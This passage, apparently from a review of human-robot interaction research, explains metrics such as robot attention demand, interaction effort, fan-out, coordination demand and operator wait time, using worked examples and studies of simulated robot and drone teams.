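where *M* is the number of people, *N* is the number of robots, *R* is the total reward the robots earn (a numerical score for how well they do their tasks) and *H* is the total time people spend helping them. The 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. This is roughly operator minutes per task turned upside down: if a delivery is worth 1 point, robot A earns half a point per operator minute at either speed. *IIFL* (2023), a later work on fleets with several human supervisors, adopts the same measure.

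Human time here includes driving a robot remotely and physically resetting one that cannot continue, such as a delivery robot lying on its side. Hoque and colleagues also set a minimum time that a person must spend driving a robot before moving on, to reduce what they call thrashing. Such a rule would prevent a pattern of visits like robot C's. In simulations with 100 robots, their method for choosing which robots to help achieved a return on human effort up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it with. A high return can therefore reflect good allocation of people's time as well as capable robots.

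Operator minutes per task is a fair comparison only between robots that do comparable tasks, because a robot that carries loads 20 metres will need less help per delivery than one that carries them across a hospital. The measure also does not include how long people wait for the result. Robot A at half speed would take the same amount of staff time, but it would serve a ward badly if the ward needed a blood sample at the laboratory within half an hour. Reporting the average time to complete a task as well would show this difference.

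### Interaction effort and thinking time

All of these calculations measure an intervention by how many minutes it takes. Olsen and Goodrich also use a broader measure, interaction effort, which covers everything an intervention requires of the person, including mental work. They expect it to be closely related to interaction time in most cases. They treat it as a quantity without units, which can show that one interface takes less effort than another but not how much effort either takes. They divide it into subtask selection, context acquisition, planning and expression.

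Subtask selection means deciding which robot or task to attend to next. An interface can take this decision away from the user by presenting each robot in turn, but then a robot in serious trouble may have to wait. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security guard whose screen cycles through the cameras in a building and who may miss a fast intrusion. The interface can instead display all the robots and let the user choose. That should produce better choices, but the effort grows with the number of robots. Software can also direct the user to whichever robot seems to need help most, but this can work badly if the criterion is poor. If the software ranks robots by lack of progress, for example, a robot with a broken wheel will keep coming to the top of the list, even when it would be best to abandon it.

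Context acquisition is the work of understanding the chosen robot's situation. A user who switches to a robot's front camera can see what is ahead of it, but has to remember or search for what is beside or behind it. If the robots are of different types, the user also has to recall what this one can do. Automatic selection may make this harder, because the user doesn't know why the software picked that robot. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that context acquisition is the main limit on how many robots one person can run.

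The user then plans what the robot should do. The effort this takes depends on the difficulty of the task and on how well the user understands and trusts the robot. An interface can help by suggesting a route, but a bad suggestion distracts the user. Smarter robots do not always make planning easier, since their behaviour may be harder to predict.

Expression is turning the plan into commands. A user may know that the robot should pass behind the tree but have to enter this as a series of compass directions and distances. Olsen and Goodrich believe that this translation usually takes most of the effort, rather than the physical movement of the hands.

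Only expression is sure to appear in a log. An observer cannot tell whether someone sitting still in front of a screen is planning the robot's next move or thinking about something else. Olsen and Goodrich note that eye-tracking experiments had found different gaze patterns in different behavioural states, but that eye trackers were hard to use in many places where robots are useful.

Researchers still have to infer mental work from what they can see. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) describes a system for people who assemble products alongside a robot. It uses video to estimate how much of a worker's attention goes to the assembly area, the stored parts and the instructions, and how often that attention switches. It also classifies periods of joint work with the robot as hesitation when the worker's hands barely move. The worker might have been unsure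 when the robot would hand over a part, or might have found the interaction difficult in some other way, but a worker who was resting would presumably look much the same.

Olsen and Goodrich's solution is to estimate the effort indirectly, from how much other work the person gets done. Rearranging the formula for free time gives

interaction time = neglect time × (1 − free time) ÷ free time.

For robot A this is 9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1 minute, as expected. Free time is hard to observe, but an experimenter can substitute performance on a second task, such as arithmetic. If robot A's operator solves 80% as many problems as they would with no robot to run, the estimate is 9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.25 minutes per intervention. If the log shows only 1 minute, the remaining 1.25 minutes may be thinking, looking and switching between tasks that the log did not record. The estimate is rough because a person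 can have free time and still do arithmetic badly, so Olsen and Goodrich recommend it for comparing interfaces rather than measuring minutes.

An experiment with voice commands shows how the share of clock time and the second-task measure can give different results. In *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (Amine, Aldilati and colleagues, 2023), 10 people directed two simulated delivery robots and worked on a real jigsaw puzzle in between. They gave orders by speaking to Amazon's Alexa or with a mouse and keyboard. "Time not interacting" in the table is what Amine and colleagues call neglect time, though it is based on what the person was doing, not on when the robots' performance fell.

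| Average per run | Voice | Mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Time interacting | 111 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Time not interacting | 142 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Robot attention demand | 44% | 75% |
| Time to finish the robots' tasks | 254 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Puzzle pieces placed | 13 | 8 |

The robots completed all their tasks with both methods. Voice commands reduced the share of clock time spent on the robots by 41%, but part of this drop came from the runs taking 20 seconds longer. Operator time for the same tasks fell by 37%.

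With voice commands, people had 2.4 times as much time away from the robots as with the mouse and keyboard, but placed only 1.6 times as many puzzle pieces. They needed about 11 seconds of free time per piece, compared with about 7, even though speaking left their hands free. The fall in robot attention demand therefore overstates how much more of the puzzle they got done. They may have spent some of the free time listening for Alexa's replies or watching the robots, or the later pieces may have been harder to place.

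### Monitoring as a hidden cost

Like the intervention frequency, the share leaves out monitoring, which is most of the operator's work in some jobs. In *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory measured how much a robot's autonomous abilities reduced the time its operator spent giving commands. Their robot, Urbie, ran on tracks and had stereo cameras and a laser scanner. They tested it on an easy course of about 270 metres of paved road and a hard course of about 160 metres that included grass, a kerb, a narrow path with a pole in the middle, and two flights of stairs.

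One experienced operator, who had walked both courses beforehand, completed each course four times. In two of the runs he drove the robot remotely the whole way. In the other two he could choose a distance and a direction in the camera picture, and the robot would drive there by itself while avoiding obstacles. The robot could also climb a flight of stairs by itself. The computer recorded the time and place of every mouse click and drag.

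| Course and type of control | Share of time giving commands | Seconds of commands per metre | Length of run in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, remote driving | 99% and 92% | 0.79 and 1.29 | 264 and 380 |
| Easy, autonomous | 30% and 26% | 0.40 and 0.35 | 355 and 370 |
| Hard, remote driving | 81% and 79% | 2.04 and 2.27 | 423 and 459 |
| Hard, partly autonomous | 51% and 45% | 1.46 and 1.44 | 448 and 488 |

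Morfopoulos and colleagues report reductions of 40 to 70% in interaction time, which match the average falls in its share of clock time, 40% on the hard course and about 70% on the easy one. Interaction time per metre, which is closer to operator time per task, fell by about a third on the hard course and about two thirds on the easy one. (The first run is uncertain, because its listed speed of 1.24 metres per second would give a time of 222 seconds, not 264.) The experiment had one operator and two runs of each kind, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between people, but the difference on each course is far larger than the difference between repeated runs.

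The autonomous runs were no faster overall. Urbie drove faster by itself than the operator would have found comfortable, but he could only choose points the camera could see and had to wait for the robot to finish one leg before setting the next. The autonomous stretches averaged between 10 and 19 seconds, so even if the operator had been able to turn to other work, he would have had to do it in pieces that short, much like robot C's operator.

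The operator could not turn to other work during a run. He watched the robot's camera picture throughout, because Urbie could not detect drops such as kerbs and sunken planters or tell that a car was moving. On the hard course he cancelled one leg to keep the robot away from a planter, and he took over to ease it down a kerb. Morfopoulos and colleagues did not time his attention separately, but they call the need for it "a critical flaw" in any real application. If monitoring counts as time spent on the robot, the share was 100% in all eight runs, with or without autonomy.

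The figures for remote driving have a smaller version of the same problem. They fall below 100% because the log counted the operator's occasional pauses to look around as time without interaction. On the first easy run, he drove aggressively and, according to the paper, a little unsafely, never stopping to get his bearings, and the logged share was 99%. On the second, he was more careful and the share was 92%. Counting the other 8% as free time would mistake the operator's caution for robot autonomy.

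Monitoring can make a robot less autonomous on some definitions even when nobody intervenes. According to Kim and colleagues, the predominant definition in human-robot interaction is the degree to which a robot operates "without continuous supervision or intervention", and Urbie needed continuous supervision. Yanco and Drury's percentages depend on whether a person must control the robot, so a robot would be rated 100% autonomous even if an operator watched it all day, as long as they never touched the controls.

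One proposal is to add a term for monitoring to the robot attention demand. Abou Saleh, Karray and Morckos (2012), in *Modelling of robot attention demand in human-robot interaction*, base theirs on trust. As Amine and colleagues present it, the direct demand is the usual formula, and the indirect demand is the neglect time multiplied by (1 − trust), where trust runs from 0.1 for "very low" to 0.9 for "very high". The direct demand is a fraction and neglect time is a number of minutes, so adding them makes sense only if neglect time is also a fraction of the cycle. For robot A, that gives:

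| Operator's trust | Direct demand | Indirect demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (0.9) | 10% | 90% × 0.1 = 9% | 19% |
| High (0.7) | 10% | 90% × 0.3 = 27% | 37% |
| Very low (0.1) | 10% | 90% × 0.9 = 81% | 91% |

The large correction is plausible, but it assumes that an operator with a trust of 0.7 watches the robot for exactly 30% of the time it works alone. Operators also watch for reasons other than low trust. Urbie's operator had to watch the screen because the robot could have driven off a ledge, and more trust would have made an accident more likely. Recording how long operators look at the robot or its display would be more direct, but it would miss time they spend thinking about the robot while looking away.

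A robot that calls for help when it needs it can reduce how much people have to monitor it. Hoque and colleagues restrict their fleets to robots that do this, because people who must decide for themselves when to step in have to watch the robots, get tired and cannot follow many at once. This restriction makes it more reasonable that their measure counts only the time people spend helping. But it works only if the robots can detect when they need help, which Urbie could not have done at the planter.

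## Fan-out: how many robots one person can run

Robot A takes 10% of its operator's time, which leaves room for more robots. Fan-out is the number of similar robots one person can run effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich define it as 1 divided by robot attention demand, so

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

For robot A this is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10, and for robot B it is 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3. An operator with three robots like B attends to one until minute 10, another until minute 20 and the last until minute 30. By then the first has worked alone for 20 minutes and needs attention again. With a fourth robot, each would have to work alone for 30 minutes, 10 minutes longer than it can.

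In their 2005 paper, Crandall and colleagues explain the ratio as the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one works alone. The 1 added to the ratio counts that robot. Any fraction in the result represents spare time. If robot B could work alone for 25 minutes, the formula would give 3.5, but the operator could run only three robots, with 5 minutes free in each cycle.

*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) arrives at the same rule with a different aim. In its system, one person runs several robot arms. Software carries out the parts of a task it can plan, and the person demonstrates the rest. To keep the person busy, the minimum fleet size is one more than the ratio of the person's working rate to the software's. Olsen and Goodrich treat the same number as a maximum because they want to keep the robots busy. The operator has time to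 spare with fewer than ten robots like A, and some of the robots have to wait if there are more than ten.

### Conditions behind the formula

The formula applies to identical robots with independent tasks. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects another's performance. The formula also assumes that the operator reaches each robot exactly when its neglect time is up, and that switching between robots takes no time beyond what the interaction time already includes.

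*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) requires that a team of different robots together take no more than 100% of the operator's time. The 2005 paper requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One robot A and one robot B together take only 43% of an operator's time, so they pass the 2003 test, but they fail the 2005 test because robot A can work alone for only 9 minutes and a visit to robot B lasts 10.

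Switching time reduces fan-out most for robots that need frequent attention. If the operator needs 20 extra seconds per visit to get oriented, fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75 for robot A, but from 10 to about 3 for robot C, which needs attention every minute.

Perfect timing is unlikely when robots need help at unpredictable moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from a single robot to estimate how much of one person's time ten robots would take. In its test-tube task, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of intervention, so ten robots would occupy the person for about 31% of the time. According to the paper, such averages don't put an upper limit on how many robots might call at once or how long they would wait. In 2007, Cummings, Crandall and colleagues had extended the formula to include this waiting.

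### Activity time in place of neglect time

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea with a slightly different equation:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time runs from a user's command until the robot completes it, stops making progress or receives a new command. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, still describes fan-out in terms of activity time and interaction time.

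Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot can be working while its user watches or steers it. Olsen and Wood relate the two by

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time,

where overlap is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active. A car moves almost all the time its driver is steering, so its overlap is about 1. Its neglect time is close to zero, which makes activity time about equal to interaction time and gives a fan-out of 1. A factory robot that stands still for a day of setup and then runs for months has an overlap of 0 and a very high fan-out.

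Dividing by interaction time turns Olsen and Wood's equation into fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + *overlap*, where the other equation has + 1. If robot A keeps working while its operator instructs it, both equations give 10. If it stands still, Olsen and Wood's equation gives 9, because the operator still runs ten robots but one of them is always stopped to receive instructions.

Olsen and Wood first used the neglect time of robots left entirely alone, but it was much too long to fit the equation. They also had no good measure of overlap. Videotapes showed that users stepped in early and set cautious goals. Activity time avoids these problems because it is measured during actual use.

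Olsen and Wood considered two ways to measure fan-out. The first is to give people more and more robots until their performance on the task stops improving. The team size at which this happens is called the performance plateau. Finding it takes a lot of time, because an experimenter who expects it somewhere between 4 and 12 robots has to test many people at each size, and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours. The second way, which takes less testing, is to give each person far more robots than they can use, check at regular intervals how many are active, and take the average. Olsen and Wood chose this method, although they note that the surplus robots add to the person's mental load.

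Interaction time is hard to observe, so Olsen and Wood calculated it as activity time ÷ fan-out. They called the result interaction effort because they did not trust it as an exact time. Calculating it this way makes the fan-out equation true by definition, so they needed another test. They reasoned that interaction effort should depend on the interface, so it should be the same for robots of different abilities that share one interface.

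### The robot races

Olsen and Wood simulated three types of robot that searched a maze for targets. The user directed each robot by dragging a small square to where it should go:

- A *simple* robot headed straight for the square and stopped at the first obstacle.
- A *bounce* robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could get closer to the square, but got trapped in dead ends.
- A *plan* robot could see obstacles within a certain radius and planned a route around them, so only larger dead ends trapped it.

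The first participants were students who were paid to take part individually. Some made little effort to finish quickly, and judging by the videotapes, participants could often have managed a higher fan-out. Olsen and Wood then put groups of eight people in a room and held races with cash prizes. Each maze had 18 robots and 10 targets, and users could see only the areas that robots had visited. The researchers varied the density of obstacles, and in the third competition they used a smaller display, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

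| Measure | Conditions | Simple | Bounce | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| | 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| | 35% obstacles, small display | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |
| Activity time | 35% obstacles | 4.36 | 7.82 | 14.42 |
| | 22% obstacles | 4.99 | 11.36 | 24.18 |
| Interaction effort | 35% obstacles | 3.06 | 2.77 | 2.88 |
| | 22% obstacles | 2.88 | 3.38 | 2.69 |
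| | 35% obstacles, small display | 4.48 | 3.47 | 3.63 |

In the first competition, fan-out was more than three times as high for plan robots as for simple robots, while interaction effort barely differed, as the equation predicts. With fewer obstacles, activity time and fan-out rose for all three robot types, and the differences in effort were again not statistically significant. The small display increased effort by 25 to 46%, which supports using effort to measure interface quality.

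The equation did less well in the third competition, where simple robots took significantly more effort than the other two types despite having the same interface. Olsen and Wood observed that when users ran the simple robots, with a fan-out barely above 1, they were busy entering commands for a single robot and planned very little. With the other types, they planned more and spent less time on input.

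The evidence that effort is constant is also weaker than it looks. In the mazes with fewer obstacles, bounce robots required 26% more effort than plan robots. That difference is as large as the effect of the small display on either type, so comparing two interfaces would require more data than one such competition provides.

Interaction effort is also the average time between commands. Suppose a user gives 100 commands in 300 seconds and each keeps a robot active for 15 seconds. The robots are active for 1,500 seconds in total, so on average 5 are active at once. Interaction effort is 15 ÷ 5 = 3 seconds, which is also 300 ÷ 100, the average time from one command to the next. If each command counts as one intervention, interaction effort is 1 divided by the intervention frequency for the whole team. The near-constant figures in the first competition therefore mean that people gave commands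 at about the same pace whatever type of robot they had. Motivation mattered so much because a user who daydreams between commands has a higher "effort" with the same interface.

In a fourth competition, Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. The last column of the table multiplies fan-out by speed, as a rough measure of how much ground the team covered in a given time.

| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Interaction effort | Fan-out × speed |
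|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bounce | 3 | 4.44 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bounce | 6 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bounce | 9 | 1.97 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bounce | 12 | 1.82 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bounce | 15 | 1.62 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

The fastest simple robots had a fan-out below 1, meaning users could not keep even one moving all the time. For bounce robots, effort fell steadily as fan-out fell. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that interaction time includes checking which robot needs attention and recalling what it was doing, and both take longer with more robots. Interaction time therefore depends on the number of robots as well as the interface, so a figure measured with one robot will overestimate the fan-out of a large team.

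Fan-out has the same weakness as neglect time, because a designer can raise it by slowing the robots down. Simple robots at speed 3 had nearly three times the fan-out of those at speed 9, but covered no more ground. The slowest bounce robots had the highest fan-out of their type but covered the least ground.

### Task saturation

A plateau can also occur because the task cannot use any more robots, even though the operator could run them. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. The task may be too small, as when there are only two targets to reach and a third robot would have nothing to do, or the space may be too crowded.

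Olsen and Wood ran into both problems. In their early tests, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where only a few could move at once. By the time the others had room, users were concentrating on the robots in front and tended to leave the rest behind. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved this but made the search less realistic. They also tried mazes visible from the start, but people then only had to plan routes to known targets, and the task saturated much sooner. Even in the hidden mazes, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run because fewer targets remained, so an average over the whole run understates how many robots the person could have handled.

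Beyond the plateau, performance may fall. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, found that people did better at a search and rescue task with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase. Lee and colleagues say this fits earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. But *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) points out that the limit depends so much on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal figure is impractical.

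### Predicting a team's performance from one robot's curves

Running large teams just to measure fan-out is costly, so Crandall and his co-authors tried to predict a team's performance from experiments with individual robots. Instead of one average for neglect time and one for interaction time, they used two whole curves: how performance falls while a robot is alone, and how it recovers during a visit. The method has four steps:

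1. Choose a performance threshold for a robot, and read off the neglect time, the interaction time and the robot's average performance over a full cycle.
2. Repeat this for many thresholds, which gives a list of ways to run the robot, some with more attention and some with less.
3. Choose one way for each robot in the team, and reject any combination that the operator does not have time for.
4. Of the combinations that remain, take the one with the highest total performance as the prediction.

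Suppose a robot's average performance is 0.6 if it gets 50% of the operator's time and 0.5 if it gets 30%. The operator can't run three such robots at the higher level, because that would take 150% of their time. Running two at that level and leaving the third idle gives a total performance of 1.2. Running all three at the lower level takes 90% of the operator's time and gives 1.5, which is the prediction because it is the higher total. Fan-out is 2 at the higher level and 3 at the lower one.

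The 2003 study tested such predictions in simulated mazes. Crandall and colleagues first measured the curves with 13 people and two kinds of control. In P2P, the person tells the robot what to do at the next intersection. In region of interest (ROI), the person drops a marker on the map and the robot plans and explores its own way there. They then predicted how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine goals, for every mix of the two kinds of control at each of three levels of maze complexity. Another 23 people ran the teams, with 9 to 15 trials for each combination.

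Teams with more ROI robots finished sooner, as predicted, and the predicted times were mostly close to the real ones. The large errors came in complex mazes with two or three P2P robots, where people finished much faster than predicted. The 2005 paper, which appears to describe the same experiment but gives the second group as 24 people, explains that the robots were not really independent because any robot could collect any goal. Overloaded users spread the robots around the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the others. The model had predicted that three robots would do no better than two in these situations, so it was at least right about where the operator would be overloaded.

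The model also ranked the teams in almost exactly the right order, which is what a designer needs to choose between them. But the agreement in completion times was not statistically significant, according to the paper, and a test with four possible teams of three robots provides little evidence about teams of ten.

In the 2005 paper, Crandall and colleagues measured the curves for one real robot at a time but did not test team predictions on real robots. Eight students controlled the robot in a condemned building filled with boxes, with Tetris as the second task. In the simulator, Scripted control, in which the robot follows markers on a map, was better than P2P. In the building, P2P reached higher performance, but its performance declined faster when the robot was left alone. The real robot did not know its own position precisely, so it did not always go where the user placed the markers.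 A designer who relied on the simulated curves would have chosen Scripted control even for a job where performance mattered more than saving the operator's time.

### Robots that have to work together

The users' success at spreading their robots around the maze shows that dependence between robots can help an operator, but it can also make the work harder. If two robots carry a long pipe together, one cannot continue while the other waits for instructions, and the operator cannot attend to them one at a time.

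Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, extended the neglect tolerance model to such teams with a measure called coordination demand:

coordination demand = occupied time ÷ neglect time.

Occupied time is the part of one robot's neglect time that the operator must spend coordinating its partners with it. If robot A is carrying a pipe with a partner, it might need 1 minute of the operator's attention in every 10. If the operator spends 3 of the other 9 minutes adjusting the partner, robot A's coordination demand is 3/9, or 33%. The pair then takes 4 minutes in every 10, so one person could run two pairs, or four robots, instead of ten robots working separately.

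The research group, at the University of Pittsburgh, tested the measure in a simulation in which 14 people used two robots to push a box down a hallway. Participants could also work on a matching task whenever they had time. When they steered both robots directly, nobody did any of the matching task, and coordination demand was 100%. Demand was lower when they could set waypoints for both robots and let them push together. With waypoints, two different robots took significantly more attention than two identical ones, because they pushed unevenly and needed more frequent corrections.

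In the group's second experiment, 19 people used six robots to search simulated damaged buildings for victims. Three were "explorers", which could map but had no cameras, and three were "inspectors", which had only cameras. Users could mark a victim only if an inspector was in a mapped area. The explorers' scanners had a range of 20 metres in one condition and 5 metres in the other two. In one of the 5-metre conditions, each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

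People found more victims with the long-range scanners than with the short-range ones, even though the explorers' coordination demand was higher. The researchers had expected lower demand to go with better results, but found no correlation between demand and the number of victims found. They suggest that the choice of where to search mattered more. Low demand could also be a bad sign. One user's demand was only 18.5% for explorers and 6% for inspectors, partly because they were ignoring some of the robots.

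The experiment also shows that the number of interventions and the time they take can disagree about which condition demands more of the operator. People attended to the explorers more often with short-range scanners. With long-range scanners they drew longer paths, which added an average of 1.5 seconds to each visit to an explorer, and they spent slightly more time controlling the robots overall.

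Designers can reduce coordination demand by letting the robots coordinate themselves, as Wang, Lewis and Scerri propose in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*. When the explorers followed automatically, the inspectors' coordination demand fell sharply. People also found somewhat more victims than they did with the same scanners but no automatic following, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

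An operator can also command several robots at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) argues that this raises fan-out by spreading one interaction over the whole group. If robot A's operator could instruct five robots in the same minute, they could run ten groups, or 50 robots. But this works only if a group can be left alone for as long as a single robot can. If each robot gets stuck at random moments, a group of five will need its first rescue, on average, in a fifth of the time a single robot would, and most of the gain is lost.

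### The largest team and the most effective one

Fan-out is the number of robots an operator can keep performing just above an acceptable level, which is not necessarily the number that gets the most done. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of various kinds, but the person's measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

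Whetten, Goodrich and Guo argue in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010) that an operator with fewer robots may achieve more. They had people use six robots to search simulated buildings for bombs, either alone or in pairs that shared the robots. Every 30 seconds, the researchers counted how many robots each person was actively controlling. Fan-out was 3.47 for people working alone and 2.19 per person in pairs. People in pairs found an average of 3.56 bombs each, compared with 5 for those working alone. Whetten and colleagues say that performance did not decline, and the difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight individuals and eight pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. The task may also have been saturated, because there were only five buildings to search.

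Their better argument comes from a computer simulation. An operator at the limit of fan-out returns to each robot only when its performance has dropped to the minimum. With fewer robots, the operator can return earlier or stay longer, so each robot performs better. When the simulated operator could run at most ten robots, total performance was highest with five, which left half the operator's capacity free.

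Whetten and colleagues caution that the 50% figure depends on their settings, which strongly favour small teams. The minimum acceptable performance was zero, and a standard-length visit raised a robot to only a tenth of the performance it could reach with more attention. A robot already close to its best after a standard visit would gain much less. Crandall's prediction method can handle both cases because it compares total performance at different thresholds instead of finding the largest team that meets a single threshold.

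In another simulation, two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% loss from communicating. The pair used twice as much human time for the same number of robots, so the result does not show that each person achieved more.

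## Waiting time and Crandall and Cummings's test of the formulas

The original fan-out formula assumes that the operator reaches each robot exactly when its neglect time ends. An operator with several robots is often late, and the robot then stands idle or works badly until the operator arrives. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this wait time and added it to the formula. They used simulated unmanned aircraft. Delay matters more for an aircraft than for a parts carrier like robot A, because an aircraft that waits too long may miss its target or fly into danger.

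### Three causes of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell divide wait time by its cause:

- In an *interaction wait*, the operator is already attending to the vehicle but is still working out what to do and entering the command.
- In a *queue wait*, the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- In a wait from *lost situation awareness*, the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs attention.

Suppose robot A and a second robot get stuck at the same moment, while their operator is looking out the window. Two minutes later the operator notices both, turns to robot A and takes 1 minute to free it. Both robots have waited 2 minutes because of the operator's lost awareness. During the third minute, robot A has an interaction wait and the second robot has a queue wait.

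Cummings and Mitchell consider lost awareness the hardest of these to model. Both overload and boredom can cause it, so giving the operator fewer vehicles may not prevent it.

In their experiment, 12 operators each supervised four aircraft on a mission to destroy air-defence targets within set time windows. Nine of the operators were officers or cadets, and nine had experience as pilots. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The operators changed the plans when targets or threats changed, and with most versions of the display they also armed and fired the weapons. Each operator had two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

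There were four versions of the display, with three people using each:

- *Manual* listed the schedule in a table.
- *Passive* showed the same information as a timeline.
- *Active* also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule.
- *Superactive* used the plain timeline, but the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

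| Cause of waiting | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Queue | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Lost awareness | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

Loss of awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Some people forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and others let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. The active display did badly in the busier sessions. According to Cummings and Mitchell, its users became fixated on smoothing out busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of aircraft that needed immediate help. Long queues then formed late in the session.

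The researchers had to infer lost awareness from inactivity, so they recorded it when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who was thinking without using the mouse would count as unaware, but one who was busy with one aircraft and had missed trouble with another would not. The division between the three causes is therefore less certain than the finding that aircraft spent a lot of time waiting.

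### Wait time in the fan-out formula

The revised formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

Wait time here includes only queue waits and waits caused by the operator's loss of awareness, because interaction time already includes the interaction wait. Robot A works alone for 9 minutes and then takes 1 minute of attention, so its fan-out without wait time is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. If it also waits 30 seconds for the operator each time, its fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7.

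For the busier sessions, the revised formula gave a capacity 36% to 67% lower than the original one, depending on the display. The smallest drop was with the superactive display, which automated much of the operator's work. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many aircraft a person could control. Only three people used each display, so some of the differences between displays may be due to differences between the people. The percentages are also hard to check, because the formula uses the wait in each cycle and Cummings and Mitchell do not specify whether their average waits are per event or per session.

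Adding wait time to interaction time treats it as time the operator loses. This is correct when the wait comes from lost awareness and only one robot is waiting. If robot A waits 30 seconds because its operator is daydreaming, each visit uses 1.5 minutes of the operator's time, and seven robots take up all of it. But in a queue, the operator spends those 30 seconds helping another robot, so the formula counts them twice.

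The error can be large. Suppose an operator attends to 20 robots like A in strict rotation, giving each 1 minute. In every 20-minute cycle, a robot gets 1 minute of attention, works alone for 9 minutes and waits for 10. The revised formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 10) + 1, or about 1.8 robots. But the operator keeps 10 robots active at any moment, either working or receiving attention, as the original formula predicts.

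### Three classes of measure

Crandall moved to MIT, where he and Cummings tested how well the formulas predict a team's results. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, argue that no single measure is likely to describe a team of one person and several robots. They divide the team's work into parts and propose a class of measures for each:

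| Class | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction efficiency | What happens while the operator attends to a robot | Interaction time; the robot's average performance during a visit |
| Neglect efficiency | What a robot does while the operator is elsewhere | Neglect time; the robot's average performance when alone |
| Attention allocation efficiency | How well the operator divides attention between robots | Time taken to choose a robot; waits from lost awareness; how often the operator picks the right robot |

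Robot attention demand and the original fan-out formula use only interaction efficiency and neglect efficiency. Queue waits also depend on a third class of metrics, attention allocation efficiency, since slow visits, short neglect times and poor choices about which robot to attend to can each make a queue longer.

Crandall and Cummings also set three requirements for a good set of measures:

- It should contain *key performance parameters*, which are measures of one part of the team that indicate how well the whole team does.
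- It should identify the *limits of the agents*, meaning the point at which the operator or the robots can do no more.
- It should have *predictive power*, so that measurements in a few conditions give good estimates for conditions that nobody has tested.

Predictive power is the most demanding of these standards. Crandall and Cummings explain that designers need it because the task, the surroundings and the number of robots can all change after a system goes into use, and testing every combination would be impractical. By this standard, an intervention frequency measured with two robots should help predict what happens with eight.

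### The maze experiment

Crandall and Cummings tested 12 people, most of them students, with teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 simulated robots. After training and a practice session, each person completed six 8-minute sessions, one with each team size and then two repeats. Their task was to remove objects from a maze whose layout was unknown at the start. Each object took three steps:

1. The operator dragged a marker to the object, and the robot found its own way there.
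2. The operator found a named city on a map of the United States. This took the place of work such as identifying an object in a video picture.
3. The operator sent the robot to one of two exits, and it carried the object out.

Operators could change a robot's route at any time, and messages on the screen showed which robots had arrived or needed a new destination. The locations of six objects were visible at the start, and two more appeared each minute. After 8 minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

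Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three objects more than the two-robot teams collected. But teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best results came with between four and six robots, and Crandall and Cummings take this range as the observed fan-out.

That range depends on the scoring, which subtracted one object for each robot lost. If a lost robot had counted as ten objects, the best team would probably have been smaller. On the other hand, the larger teams collected more objects from deep in the maze, and the score gave no extra credit for those.

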